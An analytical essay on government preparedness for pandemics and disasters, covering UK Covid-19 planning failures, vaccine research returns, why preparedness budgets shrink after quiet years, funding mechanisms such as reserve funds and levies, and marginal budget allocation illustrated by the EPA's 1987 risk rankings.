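The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, examined how the country had prepared. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the inquiry's first report, concluded that the government had planned for influenza almost to the exclusion of everything else. Its national risk assessments had one worst-case scenario for pandemic flu and another for every other new infection:

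| Year of assessment | Deaths from pandemic flu | Deaths from another new disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain by June 2023. Officials had based the smaller scenario on the 2003 SARS outbreak, which killed 774 people worldwide and nobody in Britain. They also repeatedly stated in risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan but never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

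The flu plan's more basic weakness was the assumption that a pandemic virus would spread whatever officials did. They therefore planned to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, and had no system they could expand quickly in an emergency to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. Matt Hancock told the inquiry that this assumption did more harm than choosing the wrong virus. As health secretary, he had been responsible for the plan for a year and a half when Covid-19 arrived, so he was partly criticising his own department's work.

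The two mistakes were connected, because officials who expected flu had less reason to build a contact-tracing system. Flu usually passes from one person to the next within two or three days, which leaves little time to trace contacts. Officials did assume that tracing would contain a small outbreak of a SARS-like virus, but they never considered what would happen if such a virus infected millions.

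Hallett accepts that flu was, and still is, the largest predictable threat, but she argues that another coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, a related disease that first appeared in 2012. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, replied that the unit didn't have the staff to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Extra planners would have cost very little next to the Tamiflu order, but the government also failed to act on much of the planning it had done. It ran a flu exercise in 2016 that produced 22 recommendations, and it had completed eight of them by June 2020, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*.

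Hallett concludes that failing to prepare costs vastly more than preparing. She supports this with the enormous total cost of the pandemic, but even an excellent plan would have prevented only part of that. A fair comparison would weigh the plan's cost against the losses it would have avoided, which she doesn't estimate.

### The vaccines for Covid-19 and mpox

The best results came from research. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19* (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023) traces the Covid-19 vaccines to two earlier scares. Work on SARS helped American government scientists quickly choose the new coronavirus's spike protein as the part a vaccine should target. The search for better flu vaccines had sped up the development of mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus. A 2006 law on pandemics and bioterrorism also let the government sign contracts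 for several possible vaccines at once.

The US government spent $337 million on research behind the mRNA vaccines before the pandemic and another $31.6 billion after it began, mostly on buying doses, according to Lalani and colleagues (2023) in the *BMJ*. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimate that vaccination saved 14.4 million lives worldwide in its first year, while Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimate 2.5 million up to 2024. Both figures cover all Covid-19 vaccines, many of which didn't use mRNA.

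Even the lower estimate is a very large return on the early research, but $337 million understates the cost because it counts only projects that contributed to the successful vaccines. In 2003 nobody knew which projects those would be, so a government that wanted the same result would have had to pay for many failures too. Lurie used to run the US health department's preparedness office, which gives her some stake in this account, although she and Sharfstein sharply criticize the rest of the American response.

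The second success came from preparing for smallpox. The older smallpox vaccine contains a live virus that multiplies in the body, which makes it dangerous for people with weak immune systems. In early 2003, before the reports of heart inflammation, American officials began paying companies to develop safer vaccines. In 2004 they signed a further $177 million contract with Acambis and Bavarian Nordic. Smallpox never came back, but in 2022 mpox, formerly called monkeypox, spread through dozens of countries, mostly among gay and bisexual men. Bavarian Nordic's vaccine worked against both viruses and was safe for people with HIV.

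The stockpile did much less well. The United States held more than 290 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2015, according to *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis*, but most were of the older kind. It had let about 20 million doses of the safer vaccine expire, and when the outbreak began it had only about 2,400 usable doses in the country. It owned far more in Denmark, but much of that was frozen in bulk and not yet in vials. In August, regulators stretched the supply by allowing clinics to inject a fifth of the normal dose into the skin.

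Deputy and colleagues (2023), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, used American health records to estimate that two doses of the vaccine cut the risk of mpox by 66% and one dose by 36%. New cases began to fall in August 2022, when few people had received both doses. Many men had also reduced their number of sexual partners, so the vaccine explains only part of the decline. Still, no safe vaccine would have been available without the smallpox programme.

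### Whether preparedness scores predicted Covid-19 deaths

A broader test is whether countries that looked well prepared did better. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain second, but more than a million Americans went on to die of Covid-19.

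Early studies suggested that the scores were useless or worse. Haider and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores did not detect Covid-19 faster or have fewer deaths. But such comparisons are biased against well-prepared countries in two ways. High scorers tend to be rich countries with older populations, and Covid-19 was much deadlier for old people. They also have better laboratories and death records, so they count more of their deaths. Hallett cites just over 7 million reported deaths worldwide, against an estimated 22 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times).

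Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, corrected for both problems by using excess deaths and adjusting for age. With these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower death rates on average, although the United States remained an obvious exception. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, but the corrections are still reasonable.

They don't settle the question, because a large study in the *Lancet* had already adjusted for age and unreported infections and reached a different answer. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) compared 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower, however, in countries where people trusted the government and one another. The two studies used different measures of harm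 and covered different periods, and neither can fully separate the effects of preparedness from those of wealth and good government. Together, they suggest that the scores measured something useful but missed much of what affected outcomes.

The choice of what to score may explain part of this. In *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, Kirchhelle (2022) points out that American and British experts dominated the international reviews of preparedness. The reviews rewarded what those two countries did well, such as central coordination and rapid analysis of outbreak data, and overlooked the decline of their local laboratories.

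### Judging insurance by its outcome

An unused stockpile may have been a sensible purchase, just as a household whose home doesn't burn down has not wasted its insurance premium. But people can use the same argument to excuse any purchase, including a drug that doesn't work.

A decade without a severe pandemic is weak evidence of whether the buyers of the Tamiflu stockpile judged the risk correctly. Suppose one official thinks the chance of a severe pandemic is 5% a decade and another thinks it is 1%. Both would expect ten years to pass without one, the first with 95% confidence and the second with 99%. If that happens, a minister who had thought the two equally likely to be right should be 51% confident in the second official.

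A severe pandemic would be much stronger evidence. The minister should then be 83% confident in the first official's estimate, because the pandemic was five times as likely under that estimate as under the other. It still wouldn't show that the stockpile was a good purchase, since the drug might have failed.

In most years the outcome is therefore a poor test of the decision, but the buyer can check beforehand whether a drug works, how quickly a warehouse can ship it, and how soon it expires. Britain could have known before 2020 that it had no system for mass contact tracing, and the United States could have known before 2022 that its safer smallpox vaccine was running out. The 1976 campaign also looks worse by this standard than the stockpile that the committee member proposed. Both would have meant buying vaccine against a pandemic that never came, but with a stockpile the government could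 have waited for signs of a pandemic before vaccinating anyone, and nobody would have developed a nerve disorder from the vaccine.

### Spending that survived a wrong forecast

Supplies for a single disease lost the most value when the forecast was wrong. Tamiflu blocks an enzyme that flu viruses use to escape from infected cells. The Covid-19 virus doesn't have that enzyme, so Britain's Tamiflu stockpile was no help against it. The smallpox vaccinations of 2003 were just as specific, and they could not be reversed.

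Research carried over much better, from SARS to Covid-19 and from smallpox to mpox, although the viruses in each pair were closely related. Legal preparation also remained useful. The US government's power to sign early vaccine contracts worked for a virus that was unknown when Congress passed the law, and British officials turned a draft bill for a flu pandemic into the Coronavirus Act 2020.

Staff and laboratories are easier to redirect from one disease to another than supplies are, and they also do everyday work, so they count as shared capacity. American preparedness programmes often failed to strengthen them. According to Sharfstein and Lurie, some health departments after 2001 had closets full of new computers and communications equipment that couldn't connect with other systems, while neighbouring divisions lost funding year after year. When Covid-19 came, the United States had vaccines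 within a year but struggled to test people, trace contacts and deliver new antibody treatments.

Germany had a lower preparedness score than the United States or Britain, but it expanded testing faster in early 2020. Kirchhelle credits this partly to its local laboratories, which survived because the German constitution leaves many health decisions to states and towns. From the 1970s, British and American governments invested in central laboratories and rapid-response teams, and used them to justify cutting the local laboratories that did routine tests. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of laboratories from that of political decisions and mistakes, such as the CDC's failure to produce a working Covid-19 test quickly. But the history shows that a government can spend more on preparing for emergencies while cutting the local testing it will need when one comes.

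## Why preparedness money shrinks after quiet years, and what has slowed the fall

Governments tend to spend freely on preparedness just after a disaster and then let the funding shrink. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began strengthening the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005 (Healy and Malhotra, 2009, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*).

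There are at least three possible reasons why preparedness money shrinks after quiet years. Politicians may win few votes by preparing for disasters, and people who haven't seen one for years may stop expecting another. But a long quiet spell is also evidence that disasters are rarer than people feared, so part of the decline may be sensible.

### Whether voters reward preparedness

Healy and Malhotra compared the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with federal disaster spending in about 3,100 American counties. Relief meant money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness meant money spent beforehand, such as on flood defences and hurricane planning. They looked at changes within each county and removed national swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as regular flooding or a steady Republican vote, could not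 explain the result.

Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person won the president's party about 0.8 percentage points more of the vote there, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Federal spending fitted these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

Voters may not have rewarded preparedness spending because they didn't notice it. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it was for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, and more than 99% of preparedness money was for shared purposes. Voters may also credit the wrong president when a project, such as a flood wall, takes longer to build than a president stays in office, but that wouldn't explain why they didn't reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

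Survey evidence supports that reading. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government gave preparedness about 3% of what it spent on the two combined.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found even stronger support for prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

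People may be more generous in a survey than in a polling booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballot measures on disaster preparedness. Voters approved 9 of the 11 that legislatures had put to them, or 82%, compared with 75% of legislature-referred measures on all subjects. One more defeat would have put the preparedness measures below 75%, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. Still, voters were clearly willing to pay for some projects when they could read on the ballot what the money would fund.

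The survey respondents knew what each governor had spent, but voters in a real election may never hear about a flood wall that worked. Politicians may also misjudge what the public wants. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research on state politics, reports that voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief, but legislators were more willing to fund relief.

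Weak electoral rewards are a better explanation for small preparedness budgets than for shrinking ones. If voters never noticed preparedness, its budget would be low every year. A decline requires interest to rise after a disaster and then fade, and there is some evidence that it does. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain the whole drop. Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, and found that support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points, about twice the fall for relief, though most people still preferred prevention.

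### How far to trust the $15 estimate

Healy and Malhotra also estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. They found that when preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. They then converted the percentages into dollars:

- less damage: 0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion = $49.4 million
- more spending: 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million
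- damage prevented per dollar: $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = about $7.37

The other half of the $15 comes from later election cycles. Healy and Malhotra assume the protection wears out by 6% a year, and they discount future benefits at 4% a year.

The evidence that preparedness reduced damage is stronger than the evidence for the $15 figure. The 95% range is about $3 to $27, allowing only for the statistical error in the 0.105. The conversion also applies the reduction to damage across the whole country, although about two-thirds of the county records show no preparedness spending, so there was nothing to increase by 1%. The $15 is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that a government that funds the most urgent projects first will get less from the next dollar.

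The result also depends on what the money buys. Spending to improve disaster response, such as training and contingency planning, had no measurable effect on damage. Public health grants pay for a lot of this kind of work. Such spending may still be worthwhile, because the study counted damage to property and crops, and a trained emergency crew may save lives without reducing that damage. The $15 figure is reasonable evidence that the United States spent too little on things like flood defences, but it can't be used to estimate the value of preparedness at a health agency or a body that oversees AI.

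### How people learn from quiet years

American homeowners decide every year whether to buy flood insurance, and a recent flood barely changes the price, so their purchases are a useful measure of how worried they are. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked purchases around 643 large floods. The number of policies in flooded communities rose by up to 9%, then fell steadily, and after nine years he could no longer detect an effect.

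Most of these places had decades of flood records, so one more flood should have changed people's estimates only a little. If a town has flooded in 5 of the past 50 years, a flood the next year raises the average from 10% to about 12%. But someone who moved there five years ago and counts only the floods they have seen would raise their estimate from 0% to 17%.

Gallagher simulated how homeowners would respond to a flood if they used the full fifty-year record of floods. The simulated response was smaller and faded more slowly than the real one. He got a better match by assuming that people give less weight to older floods. A version in which nobody forgets, but newcomers know only about floods since they arrived, also worked in many cases. In that version, moving rates of about 5.5% a year are enough to produce the rise and fall. Ministers and senior officials change jobs much faster than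 that, so knowledge of a disaster could disappear from a government even if no individual forgot it.

News coverage also affected purchases. Communities that had not flooded, but shared local television stations with a flooded one, increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded community did. Even distant communities did this, whether or not the two places had similar flood histories. Some of those buyers were probably reacting more to the coverage than to any new information about their own risk.

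People who buy insurance do not necessarily support public spending, however. Bechtel and Mannino found that people affected by a disaster in the past ten years gave no more of the $100 million to preparedness than other people did. Because the question covered ten years, the effect may already have faded for some of them. Telling people that more preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion raised the amount they gave slightly, by about $5 million.

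Experiments suggest that how people learn about a risk affects how much weight they give it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, contrast people who read the odds, as on a drug leaflet, with people who rely on their own experience, as when crossing a busy street. People who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight, while those who learn by sampling the outcomes tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are.

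Even people who know the odds can change their behaviour after a few quiet rounds. In one type of experiment, people choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, so the average loss is the same. At first they tend to accept the small certain loss, much as a government does when it pays for preparedness every year. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they tend to prefer the gamble.

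Chance explains some of the neglect of rare events. A 1-in-20 event fails to appear in 20 draws 36% of the time, and someone who has never seen it has little reason to worry about it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people neglect rare events more than such small samples can explain. If they are right, a longer record will help officials but may not be enough, because people can know the odds and still act as if the event won't happen. Their evidence comes from simple games with small stakes, though, and a health ministry has advisers and written risk assessments that the players do not.

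### How much of the fall is reasonable

Suppose two agencies both expect a severe outbreak about once every 20 years, or 5% a year, but one has much better evidence. A gamma distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about how often something happens. It has two settings, a shape and a rate. Roughly speaking, the shape is the number of past events that the agency's evidence is worth, and the rate is the number of years of records it is worth. The updated estimate is:

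expected events per year = (shape + new events) ÷ (rate + new years)

The agency with weak evidence has a shape of 1 and a rate of 20, as if it had seen one outbreak in 20 years. The better-informed agency has a shape of 5 and a rate of 100. If no outbreak happens, their estimates fall at very different speeds:

| Quiet years | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
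| 10 | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 40 | 1.7% | 3.6% |

After 20 quiet years, the first agency should halve its estimate, while the second should reduce its estimate by only a sixth. If an outbreak then happens in year 21, the estimates rise to 4.9% and 5.0%. An agency with weak evidence can therefore become much more worried after a disaster, and much less worried in the years that follow, without making a mistake. Gallagher's homeowners had less reason to change their estimates this way, because they could have looked up the records.

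Twenty quiet years are weak evidence that a risk is negligible. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, the chance of going 20 years without one is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three. At 5% a year, it is still more than one in three.

The American preparedness grants have lost about 57% of their value to cuts and inflation since 2002. If funding moved in step with the estimated risk, 24 quiet years would justify a cut of about 55% with the weak evidence and 19% with the better evidence. But those years included Covid-19, and counting that one pandemic, the weak estimate would end at 4.5%, only 9% below where it started. The change in estimated risk therefore can't easily justify a cut of more than half to grants that cover both pandemics and attacks.

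A budget doesn't have to follow the estimated risk exactly. A stockpile costs more to build than to maintain, so some decline after the first large purchases is normal, though this doesn't apply to staff. The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant and that preparedness doesn't affect how often disasters happen. If the spending deterred an attacker or stopped outbreaks while they were small, it partly caused the quiet years, and cutting it could bring the danger back. An agency could at least record its estimate of the risk, and how much evidence supports it, when it receives the money. A later budget office could then work out how large a cut the quiet years would justify.

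### Making preparedness visible

If voters ignore preparedness because they don't see it, a government can try to make it more visible. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare with local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra report that between 1996 and 2000, the governing Democrats did 1.9 points better in the counties that took part than elsewhere. FEMA had chosen the communities, so they may have differed from other places in ways that also affected the vote.

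The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. Supporters credited the programme with limiting the damage there. Any votes the programme had won had gone to the other party, so the new administration had less reason to keep it.

### Paying in advance

Gallagher suggests locking in flood insurance while people are still worried, through contracts that last several years or renew automatically. He adds that some buyers may overreact, and that most already pay 30–40% more than their expected losses. Governments that commit money after a disaster may likewise lock in too much or spend it on the wrong threat.

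In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield to buy medical countermeasures, such as treatments for anthrax and smallpox. Companies had little reason to develop these products without such a commitment, since the government was almost the only likely customer and might change its mind before a product was ready. The fund lasted for the decade, but Congress moved some of it to other health programmes. Since 2014, BioShield has depended on annual funding.

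BioShield's largest early contract, worth $877 million, was for a new anthrax vaccine. The government cancelled it in 2006 after the company, VaxGen, missed a deadline for starting a trial. Because the contract paid mainly on delivery, the government lost more time than money. A more lasting drawback was that BioShield could buy products only for threats the government had formally identified, chiefly deliberate attacks. When bird flu became a major worry in 2005, the president had to ask Congress for separate money.

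Advance funding can also create costs for another budget. BioShield buys the first supplies of a new product, and the national stockpile is then supposed to take over buying it. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) lists two products that have moved to the stockpile's budget and up to eleven more that could follow by 2029. The stockpile received $980 million in 2025, but ASPR estimates that it will need about $2.05 billion in 2027. Without more money, products with no ordinary market may disappear, wasting what the government spent to develop them.

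The document is another attempted remedy. Congress requires the health department to update a five-year budget plan for medical countermeasures every March. The previous plan came out in March 2024 and the latest in July 2026, when nearly two of its five years had passed. The latest plan estimates a total need of $66.9 billion for 2025–2029, and a shortfall of $33.5 billion if funding stays at the level proposed for 2026.

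That shortfall is a poor measure of government underspending because the agencies that would receive the money helped prepare the estimate and did not weigh it against other priorities. The plan's estimate for the office that runs BioShield jumps from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. A multiyear plan costs little and can help officials anticipate future bills, but it provides no funding. About 65% of the estimated need is for emerging diseases and products that could work against several threats, and this flexibility is the plan's main protection against spending on outdated threats.

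### Reserve funds

A reserve fund holds money from year to year until an emergency happens. The U.S. health department has two such funds, and they have fared very differently.

Congress created the Public Health Emergency Fund in 1983 for any kind of health emergency. It put money into the fund in 1987 and 1993, and the Department of Health and Human Services last used it for a 1993 outbreak of hantavirus, a lung disease that people catch from rodents. By June 2023 the fund held about $57,000, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors. Congress never passed a bill that would have added $5 billion.

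The CDC's Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, which dates from 2018, has worked much better. When Zika spread in 2016, before the fund existed, the CDC couldn't find federal money for materials to warn pregnant women in Puerto Rico and eventually used private donations. Officials told GAO that preparing a request to Congress for emergency money can take two to three months. The health secretary approved spending from the fund on Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, nine days before declaring an emergency. For mpox, the approval came almost seven weeks before the declaration.

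The fund still held $541 million in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. But $600 million of the money Congress has put in came from two emergency Covid-19 laws in 2020. Regular contributions have totalled only $275 million over eight years, and they fell from $85 million in 2020 to $25 million in 2026. The CDC has spent roughly $300 million, so the fund would have run out if the pandemic had not brought in emergency money just after Congress created it.

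Money held in the fund pays for no laboratory staff or disease surveillance, and the balance equals about 60% of a year's spending on the CDC's preparedness line. The balance is also small compared with spending in a major emergency. Congress gave the CDC $25.2 billion directly for Covid-19, about 47 times the current balance. Although the fund can pay for the first weeks of a response, it can't replace a local laboratory that closed years earlier.

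Temporary grants can rebuild that kind of capacity but may not sustain it. The CDC is using about $3.5 billion from a 2021 Covid-19 relief law, plus regular funding, for a five-year programme that helps health departments hire staff and modernise their data systems. When the programme ends in November 2027, the departments may have no money to keep the people they hired. Congress can also take emergency money back, as it did in 2023 when it cancelled an estimated $1.5 billion of CDC funding.

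### Spending floors

A legal floor requires a government to spend at least a set amount on a given purpose. The closest example in the CDC's budget is the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which mainly supports everyday health work. The 2010 law that created the fund set it at $2 billion a year from 2015, but Congress later reduced those amounts. The law now provides $1.525 billion for 2026, before automatic cuts of $87 million.

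The fund has continued through quiet years and changes of government, but it has not always increased total spending, as the matching cut to ordinary chronic disease funding in 2026 shows. A guaranteed minimum from one source does little to protect total spending if legislators can cut another source to match.

A spending floor for the whole budget line would be harder to evade. The CDC's binding funding tables for 2026 come close to this, but Congress can still choose lower figures the next year. Any legislature can repeal its own floor, although it may have to do so in a public vote.

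Floors can also waste money. Suppose a law requires an agency with £50 million to spend at least 30%, or £15 million, on biological threats. If it has only £8 million of worthwhile projects that year, it must still spend the other £7 million. It may fund weak projects or relabel other work to meet the target. A law that names particular diseases makes this worse, because the agency has to keep funding work on them after the main threat has changed.

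### Industry levies

A levy on the companies whose activities need oversight makes the budget depend less on politicians' current worries. The CDC's user fees, which include charges for cruise ship inspections, raise about $2 million a year, and the amount barely changed between 2024 and 2026. Since the early 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has recovered most of its budget from the companies it regulates, even though serious reactor accidents are very rare.

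However, levies make a regulator depend on the health of the industry it charges. If ships stop sailing or reactors close, fewer companies are left to pay for the remaining staff. Companies that pay may also press for less oversight, and they can reasonably object to funding work unrelated to them, such as using cruise fees to maintain a national vaccine stockpile. For a natural influenza pandemic, there is no obvious industry to charge, so most of the money still has to come from general taxation.

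## Spending where the next pound prevents most harm

Reserve funds, spending floors and levies can stabilise a budget, but a body still needs a way to divide it. Economists' standard rule is to move money between programmes until the last pound in each prevents the same expected loss. If the last pound spent on preventing fraud prevents £5 of losses and the last pound spent on preparing for a biological attack prevents £3, moving a pound to fraud prevention prevents about £2 more. Programmes usually do their most useful work first, so each move gains less than the one before, until moving more money gains nothing.

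*Resource Allocation* (Bland, Li and colleagues, 2024), a guide to budgeting for protection against pests and diseases, gives the example of border inspections. Every shipping container costs the same to inspect, but inspectors start with those most likely to carry pests, so each extra inspection is less likely to find any.

### Dividing £100 million

In the invented country, fraud and biological attacks each have an expected loss of £400 million a year. Suppose the oversight body has £100 million, and that spending £*x* million on a harm multiplies its expected loss by:

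- fraud: exp(−0.02*x*)
- attacks: exp(−0.01*x*)

Here exp is the exponential function. Each £1 million spent on fraud cuts the remaining loss from fraud by about 2%. For attacks, each £1 million cuts the remaining loss by about 1%.

If the body spends £*x* million on fraud, it has £(100 − *x*) million left for attacks. The next £1 million then prevents about 0.02 × 400 × exp(−0.02*x*) of fraud, in millions of pounds, or 0.01 × 400 × exp(−0.01(100 − *x*)) of expected loss from attacks. The best split makes the two equal:

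1. 8 exp(−0.02*x*) = 4 exp(−0.01(100 − *x*))
2. Dividing both sides by 4 exp(−0.02*x*) gives 2 = exp(0.03*x* − 1)
3. Taking natural logarithms gives 0.693 = 0.03*x* − 1
4. So *x* = 1.693 ÷ 0.03 = 56.4

The body should spend about £56 million on fraud and £44 million on attacks. At that split, the last £1 million spent on each prevents about £2.6 million of losses, and the total expected loss falls from £800 million to £388 million.

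Funding the two risks in proportion to their size, which here means an even split, would leave a loss of £390 million, less than £2 million worse than the best split. So in this case the simpler rule does almost no damage. It does much more when the programmes differ more in effectiveness:

| Cut in fraud per £1m | Cut in attack losses per £1m | Best split, fraud / attacks | Loss remaining | Extra loss from an even split |
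| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 4% | £55m / £45m | £199m | £2m |
| 2% | 2% | £50m / £50m | £294m | none |
| 2% | 1% | £56m / £44m | £388m | £2m |
| 2% | 0.5% | £75m / £25m | £442m | £16m |
| 2% | 0.2% | £100m / nothing | £454m | £55m |
| 0.5% | 1% | £20m / £80m | £542m | £12m |

In the top row, work on attacks gets less money than work on fraud, despite being twice as effective, because £45 million already removes more than four-fifths of the expected loss from attacks, leaving little to prevent. In the fifth row, even the first pound spent on attacks prevents only 80p of expected loss, while each pound of the hundredth million spent on fraud still prevents more than £1.

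The best split also depends on the size of the budget. With the original figures, the first pound spent on attacks prevents £4 of harm, and each pound spent on fraud prevents more than that until fraud spending reaches about £35 million. A body with less than £35 million should therefore spend it all on fraud. Above that level, two-thirds of each extra pound should go to attacks, and once the budget passes about £139 million, attacks should get the larger share. Funding in proportion to the size of each harm would split the budget evenly at every level.

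The same calculation can show whether the whole budget is too small. The body could spend about £243 million before the last pound in each programme prevented only £1 of losses, so it has a good case for asking for more than its current £100 million.

In simulations for *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) found that choosing projects by the size of the risk, as many commercial risk-management products do, sometimes achieved only 60% of the risk reduction that the same money could have bought. Ranking projects by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets, which could pay for very few projects.

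Agencies often use neither method. Bland and colleagues report that Australia's national biosecurity agency typically divides its money much as it did the year before, and that Florida's environment department used to split programme funds equally between government groups.

### How the EPA compared its risks

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked about 75 of its senior managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems. They published their rankings the next year in *Unfinished Business*. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the policy analysis office that produced the report, explains why the agency wanted the comparison in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. EPA officials considered small increases and cuts when budgeting, as the marginal rule requires, but they did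 so within each programme and rarely asked whether a dollar would do more good elsewhere in the agency.

Four groups spent about nine months ranking the problems separately for cancer, other damage to health, damage to nature, and "welfare" effects such as corroded buildings and poor visibility. They had less data than they had hoped. They knew a fair amount about 30 toxic air pollutants, for example, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might also have been harmful. They had to judge whether the 30 were a small part of the problem or the worst of it.

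The results didn't match the agency's priorities very well:

| Problem | Staff's estimate of the risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoor air pollution | relatively high | low | low |
| Global warming | relatively high | low | low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | relatively high | low | low |
| Pesticides | relatively high | low | medium |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | relatively high | low | high |
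| Hazardous waste sites | medium or low | high | high |

Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its own staff's estimates of risk. Sewage plants and the clean-up of abandoned waste sites took 70% of the agency's $6 billion budget in fiscal 1990, according to Clarke's encyclopaedia entry *Comparative Risk*.

Public opinion doesn't explain everything in the table, though. Accidental releases were the closest thing on the list to a rare catastrophe. Staff and the public both considered them serious, but the agency made little effort to prevent them. The polls and the staff used different categories, so the comparison is only approximate.

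William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board of outside experts to review the work. The board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), praised the attempt but doubted many of the rankings. The 31 categories mostly followed existing laws and programmes, so they mixed pollutants with sources of pollution, such as oil spills, and with groups of people, such as workers. They also left out the loss of natural habitats, which the board considered one of the most serious risks to nature. The advisers who reviewed health risks questioned whether anyone had enough data to rank them accurately.

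The advisers first recommended that the EPA direct its efforts to the best opportunities for reducing risk, which is close to the marginal rule. Their fifth recommendation was to focus the budget on the problems that posed the most serious risks, which conflicts with the first whenever a serious risk is hard to reduce. They also argued that some risks were so grave, and recovery from them so slow, that the agency should act before it had complete data and treat the cost as an "insurance premium", but they did not explain how large the premium should be.

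### Problems with the rankings

A problem may rank low because an agency is already spending a lot on it. The staff estimated the risks that remained under existing controls, and Morgenstern thought water pollution from factories and towns looked small partly because the EPA had worked hard to reduce it. Cutting that work could bring the pollution back. He did not think earlier work explained the low ranking of hazardous waste, which seemed to pose a fairly low risk even without a long history of spending.

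The £100 million example also shows why a budget shouldn't be split in proportion to the harm that remains. After the body divides its money in the best way, £129 million of fraud remains, along with £259 million of expected losses from attacks. A proportional split would give attacks two-thirds of the budget and raise the total loss by about £23 million.

*Unfinished Business* also left out how easily the EPA could reduce each risk. This kept the project manageable. Morgenstern says it also made the project less threatening to participating staff, whose programmes might have lost money. He still suspected that neglected high-risk problems deserved more money, because the first steps in a new programme, such as research and public information, tend to be cheap and effective. He acknowledged that nobody had done the analysis to confirm this.

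Rankings also depend on value judgements that can be hard to see in the final list. Morgenstern asks whether a low risk of birth defects in future generations matters more than a higher rate of stomach illness now, and better measurements can't settle that question. The staff avoided some of these judgements by keeping four separate lists, and no problem came near the top of all four. An agency with one budget has to combine the lists, even if it never writes down the weights it uses.

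Choosing the categories involves judgement too. A broad category such as "indoor air pollution" will tend to rank above a narrow one simply because it contains more sources of harm. According to Clarke, critics of the EPA's approach objected to comparing risks at all, because they thought it assumed some pollution was acceptable. They wanted the agency to concentrate on preventing pollution.

Even with a perfect ranking, the EPA could not have moved much money on its own. GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991) describes how about a dozen laws, each with its own standards, controlled what the agency did. The EPA could move up to $1 million between programmes within the same part of its budget without formal approval from Congress, but larger changes were harder. Many laws also set deadlines, and Congress did not excuse the agency for missing a deadline because it was working on a more important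 problem. Congress had given the EPA many new duties since 1979, but the agency's operating budget in 1991 was no larger than in 1979 after inflation.

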